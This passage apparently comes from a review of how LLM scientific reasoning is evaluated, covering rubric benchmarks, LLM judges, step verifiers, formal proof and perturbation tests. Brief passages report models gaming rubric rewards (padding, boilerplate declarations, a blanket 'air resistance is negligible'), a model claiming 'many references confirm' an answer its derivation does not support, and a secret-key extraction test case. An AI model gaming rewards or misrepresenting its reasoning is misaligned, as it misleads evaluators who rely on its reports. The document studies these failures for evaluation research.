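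The 60% figure is realistic because GPT-5.2 met requirements at about that rate, averaged over all ten kinds and weighted by how often each seems to occur. The next table compares its results with those from simple multiplication. The last column gives the rate per requirement that would produce the observed result if the requirements were independent.

| Requirements | GPT-5.2 met all | Expected at 60% each | Implied rate per requirement |
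|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.2% | 36.0% | 74% |
| 3 | 29.9% | 21.6% | 67% |
| 4 | 14.6% | 13.0% | 62% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 7.8% | 57% |

GPT-5.2 did better than multiplication predicts with two, three or four requirements. It did slightly worse with five, but 5.9% appears to be 2 of 34 problems. Multiplying probabilities therefore predicts most of the fall, so "collapse" is too strong a word.

The implied rate per requirement still drops from 74% to 57%. This could mean that each requirement becomes harder to meet when there are more of them, or that problems with many requirements contain more of the difficult kinds, such as units. Testing models on the same problem with different numbers of requirements could separate these explanations.

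(The comparison uses only GPT-5.2 because some of the other figures are hard to interpret. GPT-5.1, for example, has 5.2% with five requirements, which is not a whole number of problems out of 34.)

All-must-pass scores from different rubrics aren't comparable, because an evaluator can make any model look worse by splitting one criterion into three.

### SciMIF: when the criteria are about form

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SciMIF*, built a larger benchmark of the same kind, with 2,527 problems, some including images, in five sciences. About 20% of each tested model's responses had a correct answer but violated at least one constraint, while fewer than 30% were correct and met every constraint. Judging by these rounded figures, roughly two in five correct answers, or more, violated at least one constraint.

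Many of the constraints have nothing to do with the reasoning, so this is less alarming than it sounds. One physics problem required the model to analyse the forces step by step, arrange the response in a given structure and write everything in lower case. GPT-5.2 met 95.9% of the constraints that prescribed a scientific method and 94.2% of those that prescribed a procedure, but only 51.3% of those about letters. A response that derives the right current but writes "Ampere" with a capital A violates the lower-case constraint, even though its reasoning supports its answer.

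Scores also depend heavily on how a benchmark defines a criterion. GPT-5.2 met 85.6% of the unit constraints in SciMIF but only 38.3% of the unit requirements in SciIF. The two benchmarks use different problems, but the gap is more likely due to the criteria. SciMIF mainly requires results in specified units, whereas SciIF also requires the units of the variables and a written check. It would therefore be misleading to report that "the model handles units correctly 38% of the time" without stating the criterion.

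Shen and colleagues also measured the association between getting the answer right and meeting the constraints, using a coefficient that is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. It was between 0.01 and 0.21 for the six models, so a correct answer is very weak evidence that the response followed its instructions.

### Can judges apply a rubric?

All of these scores depend on the judge applying the criteria as the evaluator intended. Su and colleagues found their two judges did not apply the same standard at first. GPT-5.1 gave an overall score of 68.7% and Gemini 3 Flash gave 88.0%, a gap of 19.3 points. After the researchers spelled out the criteria and thresholds, the scores were 79.1% and 81.4%, a gap of 2.3 points.

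One disagreement was over a response to a biology problem that used the symbols S₁ and S₂ for two concentrations of a substance. Both judges accepted the calculation, but they disagreed on whether the response had to declare S₁ and S₂ with units or could rely on a general declaration of the symbol for the substance. The criterion didn't specify this, so each judge in effect added its own requirement or waived one. Under the revised criterion, a general declaration is enough only if the response explains how S₁ and S₂ relate to it, and the response doesn't need a separate table of symbols.

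The 2.3-point gap compares only the judges' totals, so it can hide disagreement about individual responses. If two judges each pass 80 of 100 responses but fail different ones, the gap is zero even though they disagree on 40. In an audit of 50 problems, done to guide revision of the prompts, the judges disagreed about at least one requirement on 19. Each such disagreement counts as a failure because both judges must agree that a requirement is met. Some of the noncompliance SciIF reports may therefore come from the judges.

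*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on judging single criteria. Peng and colleagues collected 2,458 cases, each consisting of an output, a criterion and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports and records of programming sessions, so the results may not carry over to scientific derivations. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that a judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails.

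The best model judges scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on programming. Individual human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final verdicts, so a strong model is about as reliable as a trained person when the criteria are clear. These criteria were clearer than usual because the researchers had removed any that were ambiguous or combined several conditions. Some models also did worse at judging an argument than its presentation. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on criteria about format and 86.4% on criteria about logic.

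In an example based on a real case, a judge had to check whether an assistant avoided revealing its hidden instructions. A user asked for a secret key, and the assistant refused but explained its refusal by quoting the hidden rule against revealing keys. The judge passed the response because the assistant had kept the key secret, which was good but was not what the criterion required. A judge could make the same mistake with response C by crediting the correct second line without checking whether it follows from the first.

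Small error rates add up over a whole rubric. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every criterion in a ten-criterion rubric right only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. A wrongly awarded point can cancel a wrongly withheld one when points are added, but when a response must pass every criterion, wrongly failing one is enough to fail a sound response.

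Taking a majority vote over several verdicts helps, but Peng and colleagues found diminishing returns. Shared errors could explain this, because voting cannot remove a mistake that every voter makes. The same limit applies to SciIF, which requires its two judges to agree. This can stop a faulty response that only one judge would pass, but not one that both would pass.

### Evidence from physics exams

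Human graders have trouble with partly correct work too. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, studied 20 handwritten answers from a university exam. The problem was about a stone that someone throws from the roof of a 40 m high library. Students had to find how long it flies, how fast it lands, and whether it lands in a pool that starts 50 m away and is 200 m long. (It lands about 70 m away, so a student who got three times the distance would still correctly say "in the pool".)

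Four instructors and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, graded ten of the answers with a holistic rubric, giving one overall score from 0 to 3 for each of six skills, such as choosing the right equations. They graded the other ten with a checklist of points for specific steps in each part of the problem. The researchers measured the graders' agreement with a coefficient that is 1 if all graders give the same scores and close to 0 if their scores hardly agree.

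| Agreement among the four instructors | Holistic rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Very good and very poor answers | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Answers in the middle | 0.28 | 0.89 |

With the holistic rubric, the instructors agreed well overall but hardly at all on the answers in the middle range. This matters for unsupported correct answers because partly right responses, like C and D, fall in that range. An evaluator who reports only overall agreement could miss this disagreement.

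The checklist seems to have helped a great deal, but the evidence is thin. The two rubrics were used on different sets of answers, and only three of the answers graded with the holistic rubric were in the middle range. Some of the improvement may have come from the second set being easier to grade. In the published scores, one instructor also gave an answer 20 points on the holistic rubric, which has a maximum of 18.

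With the checklist alone, GPT-4o's scores agreed well with the instructors'. When the researchers counted it as a fifth grader alongside the instructors, the coefficient for middling answers stayed between 0.77 and 0.90. It fell to between −0.09 and 0.14 after they added a perfect answer to the prompt, with the scores the instructors had given it. At the same setting, GPT-4o gave one answer 13 points without this example and 3 with it, while the instructors had given that answer 14.5 on average. Perhaps the model started to compare answers with the perfect one instead of checking them against the list. Evaluators can't assume that a more detailed prompt will make a model grade better.

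Evaluators should test a judge on partly correct responses and keep people involved in grading. In their physics evaluation, Liu and colleagues finalized the rubrics before grading, used GPT-6 Astra for judgements that require interpretation, had 10% of the samples independently audited, and had human reviewers settle every disputed score.

### Rubrics as a training reward

If a rubric can distinguish response A from response C, developers can also use it to train models to write more responses like A. Mang and colleagues tried this with a rubric reward model, a small model that reads a problem, its rubric and a response, writes an analysis, and gives a score from 0 to 10. They built it in three stages.

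1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem. The criteria targeted the ways in which faulty reasoning can reach a correct answer, for example by requiring an explicit check that a divisor isn't zero. The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference answer.
2. Gemini scored many responses against these rubrics.
3. A model with four billion parameters learned to reproduce Gemini's scores.

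The researchers then used the F1 score to measure how well the reward model detected faulty solutions that reached correct answers. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are faulty with the share of faulty solutions that the model flags, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The rubric reward model scored 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a model of similar size that had only a general description of the six failure types and 0.381 for a reward model that scores individual steps without a rubric.

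An F1 of 0.693 is a clear improvement, but detection is still far from reliable. The best cut-off was the strictest one, which treats every solution with fewer than 10 points as faulty. Even among solutions with full marks, 17.6% were faulty, compared with 98.2% of those with 0 points.

For the main experiment, Mang and colleagues trained two copies of the same small model on about 9,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for correct final answers and the other according to its rubric score, keeping everything else the same. They then counted the flaws in correct answers from both copies.

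| Flaw | Trained on answers | Trained on rubric scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained jumps | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 | −22% |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 | +76% |

Unexplained jumps fell the most, as expected, since a rubric gives no points for missing steps. The copy trained on rubric scores also wrote longer derivations, which probably explains the increase in harmless errors, because more steps leave more room for slips. Most readers would accept this tradeoff, since a slip is easier to repair than a missing derivation.

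The copy trained on rubric scores also solved more problems. The researchers let each copy try every problem from a 2024 competition set 1,024 times and counted the problems with at least one attempt that was both correct and sound. The share rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Rewarding the derivation therefore didn't reduce correct answers, at least for this small model in mathematics.

The main reason for caution is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training, and judged the final results. If Gemini tends to overlook a certain kind of error, training won't discourage it and the evaluation won't reveal it. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement, with an F1 of 0.90 and no bias toward the model trained on rubric scores. This makes a large bias unlikely, but the comparison covers only a sample. They also didn't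 test Gemini as a scorer without rubrics, because it would have cost too much, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the rubrics and how much from using a strong model to score.

A model can also learn to raise its score without reasoning better. Mang and colleagues argue that their model did not learn to pad its responses, since longer responses were less likely to be both correct and sound (a correlation of −0.24). But harder problems lead to both longer responses and more errors, so this correlation would probably appear even if the model had learned to pad. A better test would compare responses of different lengths to the same problem.

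The danger is greater when a model is rewarded in training for including the required statements. Su and colleagues trained a small model with a reward that weighted the SciIF requirements at 0.7 and the correct answer at 0.3. A response with all the required statements and a wrong answer thus received more than twice the reward of a correct answer without them. The share of responses that met all their requirements rose from 2.1% to 7.0%, while compliance with the requirement to declare symbols and constants rose from 5.9% to 24.5%. Declaring symbols is useful, but a model can learn to do it without understanding the problem any better.

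The stone rubric has the same weakness. It gives a point to any response that says air resistance is negligible, so a model trained on it would soon learn to say this every time, even about a table-tennis ball, for which it is false. The criterion should require a reason why air resistance is negligible for this object and this height, and the training problems should include some for which it isn't.

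## Checking a derivation step by step

In a step-by-step check, the checker reads the derivation in order and checks whether each line follows from what came before. This doesn't require a list of expected lines, unlike the rubric for the falling stone, which works because its author knew in advance which lines a good response would contain.

### The procedure

1. Split the derivation into steps, each with one claim or one short calculation.
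2. Decide for each step whether it follows from the problem, established knowledge and the earlier steps.
3. Report the first step that does not. If there is none, the derivation passes.

Guo and colleagues score a solution as the product V₁ × V₂ × … × V_n, where V_i is 1 if step i follows and 0 if it does not. One bad step therefore makes the score zero.

Applied to response C, the check goes like this.

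| Line of response C | True? | Follows? | Unit check |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = gt² | no | no, a fall from rest gives h = ½gt² | passes |
| t = √(2h/g) | yes | no, h = gt² gives t = √(h/g) | passes |
| t = √4 = 2 s | yes | yes, from the line above | passes |

The checker reports the first line. The unit check missed this error because the missing ½ has no units. Checking whether each formula is correct isn't enough, because the formula in the second line is correct but doesn't follow from the first line, which would give √2 ≈ 1.41 s.

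Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, a system for checking long solutions, justify reporting only the first error on the grounds that later steps may be valid in isolation but rest on a faulty premise. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark for checkers, had annotators mark such later steps as wrong too. If step 1 is 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong under this rule, though many teachers would give credit for step 2. The choice of rule doesn't affect which error comes first, but it changes the number of steps counted as faulty.

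### Hard cases

A checker that stops at the first error can reject a sound derivation if the response corrects that error later. For example, a response might write h = gt², then add the missing ½ and continue with h = ½gt². Long model reasoning contains many such false starts. Wu and colleagues therefore have one model summarise the reasoning, keeping only the steps that contribute to the answer, and a second model look for the first error in the summary. This reduces the work of checking, but the second model checks only the summary, so it will miss any error that the first model silently corrected.

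Grading rules differ on whether to count an error that doesn't affect the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, told their judge to ignore typos and side remarks that later reasoning doesn't use. This rule suits someone who wants to know whether the answer has support. It still counts two errors that cancel, so response C would fail. The Hard2Verify annotators had to mark any step with a mistake as incorrect, which suits someone who will copy formulas out of the text.

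Checking a derivation against a reference solution can penalize a valid but unusual method. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, gives an example that asks for the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at x = 1.3 in a flow with velocities u = −xy and v = x² − 2y². The reference solution calculates two slopes there, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts them to get 3.9. One response first simplified the formula to 3x, then got 3.9 in a single step. This solution is arguably neater, but it received only a third of the credit for coverage because it stated one of the three reference values.

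**A skipped step.** Grading instructions differ in how they treat a bare "2 s". The grading prompt in *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark for checkers, counts a missing derivation as correct by default. The field theory judge sets such a response aside as having too little derivation to assess. Hard2Verify gives no credit for unsupported claims, and if a proof skips a second case as similar to the first, the annotator has to confirm that the argument also applies to the second. The PRIME rule would be risky as a training reward, because a model could avoid errors in its derivation by leaving the derivation out.

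### What each kind of checker can certify

| Checker | What a pass means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | A knowledgeable reader found no fault in the steps or premises | Slow, and experts disagree |
| Step-scoring model | The step looks like those that got good labels in training | The labels may not measure correctness |
| General model as critic | The model found no error | Often too lenient |
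| Numerical or symbolic software | This calculation is right, or these two formulas are equal | Cannot tell whether it was the right calculation to do |
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated premises | The premises may be false |

Human experts are the standard for checking the rest, but they are slow. For Hard2Verify, grading one olympiad solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing the grades took another 63. Experts also agree less about steps than about final answers. In a study by Gull and colleagues, three engineers labelled each of 300 responses. Their agreement was 0.97 for final answers and 0.78 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

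A step-scoring model, also called a process reward model, scores each step, and the evaluator treats steps below some threshold as wrong. Some of these models learn from human labels. Others learn from automatic labels, which a program produces by having a language model continue from a given step many times and recording how often it reaches the right answer. As Pandit and colleagues point out, this measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer rather than whether the step is correct. A model that has written the false formula h = gt² may well still reach 2 s, as response C did, and the formula would then get a good label.

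### Hard2Verify: misses and false flags

Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems ask for a proof, so a checker can't rely on knowing the final answer. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, 1,080 as correct and 780 as incorrect. The table shows how often some of the 29 tested checkers disagreed with the mathematicians.

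| Checker | Faulty steps missed | Correct steps falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% |
| UniversalPRM-7B (step-scoring) | 51.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (step-scoring) | 77.9% | 10.5% |

The weak general models hardly ever raise a false alarm because they hardly ever raise an alarm. A low rate of false flags therefore says little without the rate of misses beside it. (The step-scoring models seem to have had only about half of the solutions to check, so their rows are only roughly comparable.)

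GPT-5 does better on whole solutions than on individual steps. The percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct, and GPT-5 wrongly failed 6 of these and passed 10 of the 158 faulty ones. Part of the difference comes from the rule about inherited errors. If a critic finds the first error but doesn't mark four later steps that depend on it, it gets four misses even though it correctly fails the solution.

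Finding the exact place of the error is harder. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly for the first faulty step, it named the right one in 99 of the 158 faulty solutions. When it instead had to label every step, and the researchers took the first "no" as its answer, its accuracy averaged over correct and faulty solutions rose from 70.6% to 76.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5% to 66.1%. Some weaker models got worse at finding errors this way.

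Guo and colleagues also report that checking each step separately raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score for detecting faulty solutions from 75.9% to 83.4%. The starting score is only slightly above the 75.2% that a checker would get by flagging every solution, since 88 of the derivations for their 146 problems with definite answers were faulty.

Models check steps more accurately when they reason longer, but taking a majority vote over several short checks may not help. Raising gpt-oss-120b from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest increased the harmonic mean of its accuracies on correct and faulty steps from 61.5% to 74.6%. Taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20b brought no meaningful improvement.

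Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking is easier than solving, because models labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a checker that approves every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct, and so matches the solver's score without checking anything. It only has to catch an occasional error to score higher.

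All of these models are from 2025, and current ones probably miss less.

### PRIME: correct answers with faulty derivations

In Hard2Verify, a faulty derivation may lead to a wrong answer or to no single answer. PRIME includes a subset made up entirely of correct answers with faulty derivations, so it is the more direct test for unsupported correct answers.

Wang and colleagues filtered over seven million problems from textbooks and university exams and had several models solve the selected ones. They then had gpt-oss-120b judge each response eight times and kept only those with split verdicts. Eighteen experts labelled the remaining 2,530 responses twice, once for the final answer and once for the answer and derivation together.

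On the subset with right answers and faulty derivations, the eight checkers with published results missed between 54% and 95% of the cases.

| Checker | Faulty derivations missed |
|---|---|
| CompassVerifier | 95.3% |
| SCI-Verifier | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.1% |

The first two are specialised verifiers that mainly compare final answers, so they worked as intended when they passed these responses. Still, the result shows that "verified" does not necessarily mean that anyone checked the reasoning. An intermediate result was almost guaranteed for gpt-oss-120b, because the subset contains only responses on which it had already given conflicting judgments.

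The paper doesn't report how often these checkers flagged a right answer with a sound derivation. A checker that rejected everything would get a perfect score on this subset, so the misses alone can't show which checker is best. On the full benchmark, where both kinds of error count, gpt-oss-120b was right 81.6% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 88.6% of the time. Reasoning before the verdict made a large difference. The chat version of GPT-5 judged final answers correctly in 85.4% of cases, but answer and derivation together in only 72.4%. For the version that reasons first, the figures were 90.2% and 88.1%.

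A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In the paper's example, a response calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the circumference formula, 2πr, and gets 4π. The answer is correct because πr² and 2πr are equal when r is 2. A simple matching program rejects the response because it can't recognise "4pi" as 4π, and the program gets full credit for detecting a faulty solution.

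Wang and colleagues also used gpt-oss-120b to train models. They rewarded one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model for every correct answer, and another copy only when its derivation also passed the check. The second copy averaged 47.1% on seven benchmarks, against 43.2% for the first, although it scored almost ten points lower on SuperGPQA. These benchmarks score only final answers, so the experiment shows that checking derivations can help a model find correct answers, but not that its derivations became sounder.

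### EngTrace: a wrong rule with the right numbers

EngTrace relies on judges as little as possible for checking. Each of its 150 templates is a program that picks realistic values for an engineering problem, writes the question, and calculates the answer and every intermediate quantity. Three experts approved each template. Each response goes through three mostly automatic checks.

- Does the final answer match?
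- How many of the intermediate quantities does the response state, to within 0.5%? (A judge rules on those that the program can't find.)
- Is each displayed calculation right? For example, the program flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, because the result is 0.95263.

The arithmetic check's flags are fairly reliable. Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 they ruled on in the tested models' responses. But in the study of 300 responses, the check missed 57% of the faulty steps that experts had marked inside correct answers. About three of every four steps that the best step-scoring model flagged inside correct answers were fine.

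Nearly all the faulty steps behind correct answers in that study, 175 of 178, were slips in calculation. To test whether the checks could detect a wrong principle, Gull and colleagues had to plant some. They took 60 clean responses and changed a rule or formula in each without changing any digit. One response concerned water in a rectangular channel and needed the hydraulic radius R, which is the area A of the flow divided by the length P of the wetted edge. The altered step reads

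R = P/A = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m.

The formula is inverted, but the numbers follow the correct rule, since 6.48 is the area and 7.5 is the edge. The arithmetic is right, and the intermediate value and final answer both match. None of the automatic checks flagged this step or any of the other 59.

Four judge models looked at the same steps, at 60 other steps with one wrong digit, and at the untouched originals.

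| Judge | Misstated rules missed | Wrong digits missed | Untouched steps falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 38 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-5 | 40 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 35 of 51 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 120 |

The judges could also label a step "other", for problems that are neither conceptual nor computational. Counting those labels raises the best result to 33 of 60 caught, so some judges noticed more than the table shows.

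Some of these may not be real misses. The judge in the field theory study would have been right to ignore an inverted formula as a typo, since nothing later depends on it, but the error would matter to an engineer who copied R = P/A into a spreadsheet. A dimensional check would have caught this error, because P/A has units of 1/length, but not a wrong threshold or a wrong condition for using a formula.

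### Algebra software and formal proof

EngTrace's arithmetic check skips steps that contain only symbols, but other programs can handle them. SymPy, a free algebra library, can substitute the second line of response C into the first. This gives h = g · (2h/g) = 2h, which is impossible for a stone that starts 20 m up, so the two lines contradict each other.

A software check is less conclusive when it fails to confirm a result. On the 75 field theory problems, SymPy matched only 51 of the final answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to the reference answers, while the judge accepted all 75.

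Formal proof goes further. Before Lean can check a proof, the user has to state the premises and the conclusion in a precise language. For the stone, the statement could be

```
theorem fall_time (g h t : ℝ) (hg : 0 < g) (ht : 0 ≤ t)
    (fall : h = g * t^2 / 2) : t = Real.sqrt (2 * h / g)
```

The brackets contain the premises, and the conclusion follows the last colon. Most physicists would leave the premise 0 ≤ t unstated, but without it Lean would reject any proof, because t = −2 also solves the equation. Lean would also reject response C, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise h = g * t^2.

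Lean certifies that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that the premises are true. Suppose someone enters the premise that the stone falls at a steady 10 m/s, so that h = 10t. Lean will confirm that a height of 20 gives t = 2, and this proof is as valid as the one above, even though real stones accelerate. Contradictory premises are worse, because anything follows from them. Someone who entered both lines of response C as premises, together with h = 20 and g = 10, could prove that t = 2 and also that t = 3.

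A formal proof may also differ from the written derivation, because somebody, often a model, has to translate the derivation into Lean. If the translator supplies a better argument, the proof shows that the answer follows from the premises, but not that the written derivation was sound.

### Does the boxed answer follow from the derivation?

Physicists can't yet formalise most of their work this way, so Liu and colleagues used a language model as a judge. Their benchmark has 75 problems in quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics. Twelve of the 39 models they tested solved more than 95% of the problems. For each correct answer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then checked whether the boxed result followed from the derivation shown.

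On average over the models and three runs, 7.2% of correct answers failed. The rate was roughly 20% to 40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. The paper's denominator includes correct answers with too little derivation to judge. These can't count as failures, so the rate is biased low for models that write little.

Two of the failures show what the judge was looking for. In one, Llama 4 Maverick had to calculate a determinant from a small table of expressions. It derived 28h² + 8h for one entry, where h is a property of a quantum state, but put 8h² + 4h into the table. The second expression and the determinant are both correct, but the response never derives that expression.

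In the other example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a quantity c that depends on a parameter λ. Its last calculation simplifies to c = 2 for every λ. After the phrase "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)", the response gives the correct answer, c = −12λ² + 12λ − 2. Liu and colleagues suspect that models retrieve such answers from memory.

This check is narrower than a test of soundness because the judge is instructed to assess only whether the derivation and answer are consistent. Response C would fail because its errors cancel. Response B (t = h/g = 2) could pass because 2 follows from its false formula.

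The judge, Opus 5, is also less reliable here than on final answers. Three field theory experts reviewed 60 responses, and Opus 5 agreed with them on 98% of the verdicts about correctness but only 73% of those about support. The 27% disagreement is large compared with a failure rate of 7.2%. The paper doesn't separate the disagreements into misses and false flags, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower.

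Liu and colleagues call what they measure "faithfulness", but their check tests whether the written reasoning supports the answer, not whether it led the model to that answer, so Response E would pass.

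## Changing the question or the reasoning to see what the answer depends on

An evaluator using rubrics or step-by-step checks only reads the response. They can learn more by changing the problem or the model's reasoning and seeing what happens to the answer.

### A stone that falls 45 m

A changed-input test alters the numbers or conditions of a problem to see whether the answer changes as it should. If the stone falls 45 m instead of 20 m, response B's rule gives 4.5 s instead of the correct 3 s, so changing one number reveals that the rule is wrong. Response C's formula still gives the right time.

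Some changes expose less than others. The table compares four rules that all give 2 s for the original problem.

| Rule | 20 m, g = 10 | 45 m, g = 10 | 40 m, g = 20 | 20 m, g = 1.6 (the Moon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(2h/g) | 2 s | 3 s | 2 s | 5 s |
| h/g | 2 s | 4.5 s | 2 s | 12.5 s |
| Steady fall at 10 m/s | 2 s | 4.5 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| "2" from memory | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |

Doubling both the height and gravity leaves h/g at 2, so response B passes. Using a height of 45 m exposes all three wrong rules but doesn't distinguish B's rule from a steady fall, while moving the stone to the Moon does.

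An evaluator should therefore list the rival rules, work out the answer each would give, and choose a change that makes the answers differ by more than the tolerance. A height of 21 m would be a poor choice because B's rule gives 2.1 s, which is within the 5% tolerance of the correct 2.05 s. Changing the length will not expose the pendulum rule T = 2√L, which fails only when gravity changes.

A limiting-case test sets an input to an extreme value where the answer is obvious. Without gravity, a stone released from rest never lands, but the steady-fall rule still gives a landing time of 2 s. B's rule, h/g, is also wrong but passes this test, because h/g grows without limit as g shrinks. It also correctly gives zero for a height of zero. Changing the height by a known factor reveals the error, because four times the height should take twice as long, but h/g makes it four times as long.

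A pass shows that the model has a reliable rule for the range tested, but not that the written argument is sound. Response C would pass every column of the table, although its formula doesn't follow from the line above it. A pass also doesn't show that the rule works outside that range, such as for a fall of 2,000 m.

Evaluators can also change a detail that should not affect the answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a problem about the force that keeps an object moving in a circle. The correct answer is 18 N, and the problem also mentions the temperature of a nearby wall, which is irrelevant. When that temperature was 18 °C, the probability that a Qwen model assigned to the correct answer fell by a factor of about ten (2.3 on a natural-log scale). The model answered 6 N at every temperature, so a test that checked only final answers would have missed this effect.

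### Changes that break the usual method

Changing the numbers in a problem mostly tests whether a model has memorised the answer. To test whether it has memorised a method, the evaluator has to change the problem so that the method no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of change. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 hard competition problems, one that the original method still solves and one that it doesn't, with as few edits as possible. The table shows the accuracy of three of the 18 models tested.

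| Model | Original | Same method works | Method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |

The versions in the last column also require harder mathematics, so the drop there doesn't measure memorisation. Huang and colleagues therefore inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation.

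In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The probability that the three sit side by side is 1/12. In the changed version, the three present in order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second must therefore be in the middle, which happens a third of the time when the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must sit together and answered 1/12. It answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts, so it could solve the changed problem but sometimes solved the original instead.

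*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of test to newer models, using textbook problems about the atmosphere. The models had to write a program for each problem, and the researchers graded the number it returned.

Changing the numbers in 346 problems, with five variants of each, did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the 16 model configurations, although the test could have missed a drop of about two points. Only 173 of the 10,430 wrong answers to the variants repeated the answer to the original problem. In one of the exceptions, twelve models gave the original answer, 680.5, when the correct answer had changed to 741.3.

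Ran and colleagues then wrote 67 "traps", each of which changes one condition so that the usual method gives a particular wrong answer. They calculated that wrong answer in advance so they could distinguish models that fell into the trap from models that failed for another reason. On traps whose original problem the model could solve, the failure rate ranged from 3% for the two best configurations to 36% for a small model. Models solved only 42% of the traps that push an approximation outside its valid range, which were the hardest kind.

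One of these concerns two balls, each 4 cm across, on a frictionless plane at 43° north. Their centres start 8 cm apart, and they set off straight towards each other at the same speed V. The Earth's rotation bends both paths to the right, and the task is to find the V at which the balls just miss.

The usual method treats the paths as nearly straight. Each ball has to drift 2 cm sideways while it covers the 4 cm to the midpoint. If f is the rate at which the rotation turns the ball's direction, the drift is ½fVt² with t = 4/V, and setting this to 2 gives V = 4f. But a ball at that speed moves in a circle of radius V/f = 4 cm, so its path is far from straight over 4 cm. On a circle of radius R, each ball's closest approach to the midpoint is √(4² + R²) − R. Setting this to 2 gives R = 3 and V = 3f. In 18 of 27 runs, the models gave the value of 4f.

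The 3% failure rate is probably too favourable to the best models. GPT-5.5, which was one of the two best, proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it. (The paired engineering problems of Yang and Wang are an extreme version of the same idea, in which the change makes the problem impossible.)

### Asking for the answer alone

Another experiment keeps the problem the same but has the model answer without writing out any reasoning. If the model still gets the right number, it may not have needed the derivation it usually writes.

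A model may write out some reasoning (usually called chain-of-thought) even when the prompt forbids it, so *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compares asking for a direct answer with forcing one. To force a direct answer, the researchers write the opening of the answer and stop the model after at most 16 tokens. They also average over 24 prompt templates because small changes in wording affect accuracy.

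To investigate the unexplained jumps in their classification of faulty solutions, Mang and colleagues made their small model give only a final answer and listed its 64 top-ranked candidates for each problem. Across four sets of mathematics problems, the list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. It included the correct answer for 83% of problems whose solutions had an unexplained jump, compared with 63% of problems whose solutions were faulty in other ways.

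So the model often had some access to the answer before it reasoned. Several explanations are possible.

- The problems might be easy. This is unlikely, because the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems on its first attempt even with written reasoning.
- The model might be guessing. In one of the sets every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.
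- It might be narrowing the answer down from clues in the problem. Mang and colleagues argue that this should work much less well on problems whose answers are formulas or functions, and yet the rates there were similar.
- It might have seen the problem and its answer in training.

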